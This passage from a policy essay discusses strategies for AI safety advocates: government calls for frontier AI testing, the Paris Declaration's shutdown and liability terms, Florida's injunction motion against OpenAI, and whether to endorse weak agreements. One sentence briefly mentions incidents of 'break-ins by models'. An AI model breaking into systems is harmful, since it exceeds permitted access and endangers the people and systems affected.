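Both campaigns had to choose how precise to be. Leaving the red lines unspecified made it easier for people with different fears to sign that call, but it also lets a government ban only something that no company wants to do anyway. A ban on superintelligence is a clear demand, but it is less clear which systems it would cover. It also goes further than many supporters of regulation want, judging by the AI Policy Institute's polling.

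A deadline also needs someone who can act on it. In the landmine campaign, a government set the date and invited others to sign a treaty. The red lines campaigners set their own date, and no government convened negotiations to meet it.

### Going around the governments that object

Governments that want stricter rules can start without those that do not. In September 2026 the leaders of Norway and Finland circulated a two-page text, published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, recruited his Canadian counterpart by text message in ten minutes. Leaders and their aides described the United States as reluctant to address the risks.

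By 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries had signed, along with the president of the European Commission. They called for mandatory testing before deployment and for evaluators with enough access to assess the risks. But they addressed this request to companies and did not promise laws requiring the tests. They also asked UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI capabilities cross certain thresholds.

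Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, pointed out that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing. Although France was absent, President Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly on the same day that countries must be able to audit AI models themselves instead of depending on "a handful of private actors" (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026).

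Seven weeks later, Britain, France and Japan did sign a related text, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which cites the September call. The other signatories were six governments, five of which had signed in September, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

| | September call | Paris Declaration, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 21 countries and the European Commission | Nine governments and nine companies |
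| Outside testing | Independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment | Developers support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | No provision | Developers will be able to shut down models they control, including during training |
| Liability | No provision | Governments recognise the need for clear laws on responsibility for large-scale damage |
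| International body | Explore one that sets standards and enables verification | Explore whether a mechanism for cooperation on incidents would help |

The language on testing became weaker once companies were among the signatories. The declaration also commits signatories to comply strictly with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this adds little in a country whose authorities have set none. Its provisions on shutdown and liability go beyond the September call, and governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers. An advocate of compulsory testing, however, had more reason to quote the September call.

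Google, Meta and xAI did not sign in Paris, and neither did the American or Chinese government. Malhotra and colleagues found that officials were much less reassured by a promise when even one company in twenty stayed out. Advocates may therefore weaken a pledge's effect more by naming the companies that refused than by criticising its wording.

This route can produce stricter terms only for the countries that take it. Germany or Canada could require testing of every model sold within its borders, but neither could inspect a laboratory in California without American cooperation. The main drawback is that diplomats spend months on declarations when they could be drafting domestic laws. Any of the September signatories can require tests at home without waiting for the others.

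### Asking a court to impose the limit

American states can also sue under existing laws. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI in June 2026 for allegedly misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety, among other claims. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier files first nation state led lawsuit against OpenAI* says the state wants damages and an end to practices it considers deceptive and dangerous.

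On 28 September, the day before the White House accord, Uthmeier asked the court for much more. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reported that Florida wanted a temporary injunction, which applies while a case continues, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The state also asked the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT and to stop the chatbot from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

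Florida's motion used OpenAI's own statements against the company. OpenAI had recently said that it was pausing training on its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026). Sam Altman had also spoken in favour of slowing down. Florida's lawyers argued that OpenAI's leaders "have asked the government to tie them to the mast". Under an injunction, the company would need the court's permission to end the pause, which it could otherwise end whenever it chose. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that safety "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that the company wanted policies for the entire industry.

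The case cleared one obstacle when a federal judge found no grounds for keeping it in federal court, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026). No court appears to have ruled on the injunction yet, and Digital Policy Alert's *Florida Attorney General lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive officer* (2026) lists the motion as under deliberation.

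An attorney general can file a lawsuit without a legislative majority, even if Congress considers the subject settled. But courts have to apply existing law, and a consumer protection law is much better suited to dealing with a false claim about a product than to deciding whether a model that nobody has sold yet is safe enough to train. An order against OpenAI would not restrain its rivals, and if the court refuses the injunction, other companies will cite the decision. Even an unsuccessful motion can have some value, because it puts a detailed account of the incidents before a judge and forces the company to answer it.

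### Writing the next step into the agreement

Advocates who can influence an agreement or law can try to include terms that lead to a stricter one. The simplest such term is a review date. SB 53 has a version of this in its yearly recommendations on which models and companies the law should cover. A review guarantees discussion but may not produce a decision, as the five-year review of the forest talks showed.

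A trigger goes further by linking a consequence to an event. Under the September call, governments would meet if a model crossed a capability threshold. A stronger trigger would impose a duty, such as getting approval before releasing any model above the threshold. Legislators could also tie the duty to an incident, but then it would begin only after something had gone wrong, and a narrow definition of an incident, such as New York's, could exclude many break-ins by models. A capability trigger can take effect before any harm occurs, but it requires agreement on a test first, which governments failed to reach after Seoul.

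Kolcava recommends a third kind of trigger, an ambitious target with a deadline and a rule that takes effect if companies miss it. Congress could apply this to the White House accord by passing a law that requires government evaluators at any company that still has no external auditor on 31 December. Companies that kept their promise would lose nothing, and legislators could give them a chance to keep it without postponing the law. The main precedent is the Montreal Protocol's automatic tightening.

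A clause that leaves stronger laws in force, like the one in the revised FRONTIER Act, protects the places where advocates might still win a new limit, though it doesn't create one itself. But many companies want a national law mainly to escape differing state rules, so such a clause removes much of their reason to support the bill. Advocates may have to accept weaker duties in return for the clause.

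### Should advocates endorse a weak agreement?

Advocates usually need to take part in negotiations to get clauses that keep harder limits on the agenda into a text, and officials are more likely to invite groups that might support the result. Incrementalists therefore argue for endorsing weak agreements, because doing so gives advocates access to the people drafting the rules and a modest text gives them something to amend. After Scott Wiener's SB 1047 failed, he wrote a milder bill that became law within a year. Without it, frontier developers would have had no legal duty in California to publish a safety framework.

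Advocates who refuse to take part in a weak agreement argue that their approval would make it more reassuring. Most voters cannot judge a company's safety framework themselves, so they find an endorsement from a group known for criticising AI companies convincing. A company or minister can quote that endorsement for years, even if the group attached conditions. They also argue that people who have helped to write an agreement find it harder to call the result inadequate.

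The experiments offer only indirect evidence on this dispute. Kim and colleagues told people about Walmart's efforts to protect bees and included an endorsement from Friends of the Earth, and support for regulation rose slightly. That counts against the idea that an endorsement always reduces demand for a law. But they tested the endorsement together with the description, so the endorsement alone might have lowered support while something else raised it.

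The historical cases suggest that refusing a weak agreement works best when advocates have another way to pursue a stronger one. Landmine campaigners could reject the 1996 protocol because Canada was ready to host talks on a ban. The governments that rejected the Antalya pact at COP31 had no binding treaty to turn to, and the conference ended without an overall agreement. American AI campaigners had little to lose by rejecting the White House accord, since Trump and the companies did not need their signatures, but Sen. Mark Warner's attempt to pass a binding bill on the same day also failed. In California or New York, where a legislature is willing to act, campaigners could lose the chance of a law by refusing to support a modest bill.

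Groups can take different approaches, and one group can take several at once. The Future of Life Institute welcomed the leaders' calls at the UN, published a model bill on liability and gathered signatures for a ban on superintelligence. A group can also endorse an agreement for a limited time. It might support the White House accord until 31 December and promise to oppose it publicly if any company still has no external auditor by then. The group would keep some of its access, and its endorsement would be less useful as permanent reassurance, provided that it is prepared to withdraw the endorsement and lose that access.

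### Does constant criticism discourage agreements?

A government that expects the same condemnation for a weak agreement as for none has less reason to negotiate. Signing also gives critics much more to attack than staying out would, because they can go through the text line by line. If campaigners treat every concession as a trick, officials who argued for concessions may lose influence to colleagues who said nothing would satisfy the campaigners.

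The difference in how critics treat better and worse conduct matters more than how harsh they are overall. Suppose an advocacy group grades governments out of ten, giving zero for inaction, three for a pledge with outside audits and nine for a law requiring approval before release. A minister who signs the pledge still gets a poor grade but gains three points, and could gain another six by passing the law. If the group gives zero for everything short of the law, signing the pledge earns no points, and the minister might as well do nothing unless the law is within reach. Critics can give partial credit in words by welcoming a first step and listing its gaps.

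There is little sign that criticism has stopped governments from reaching AI agreements, which they still announce every few months despite complaints about nearly all of them. After critics attacked the German climate declaration, a better one followed, and campaigners' anger at the landmine protocol did not discourage governments from signing a ban. Opposition from industry and powerful states is a likelier explanation for missing agreements than campaigners' criticism. But nobody can count the agreements that officials abandoned because they expected no credit for them.

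The objection is more serious for companies that disclose their own failures. Florida's motion against OpenAI relied partly on incidents that the company itself had described. Other companies may decide that saying less is safer, which would leave advocates with less evidence for the limits they want. Advocates could prevent some of this by criticising silent companies at least as hard as candid ones. A law requiring every developer to report incidents would do more, because companies could no longer escape criticism by keeping quiet.
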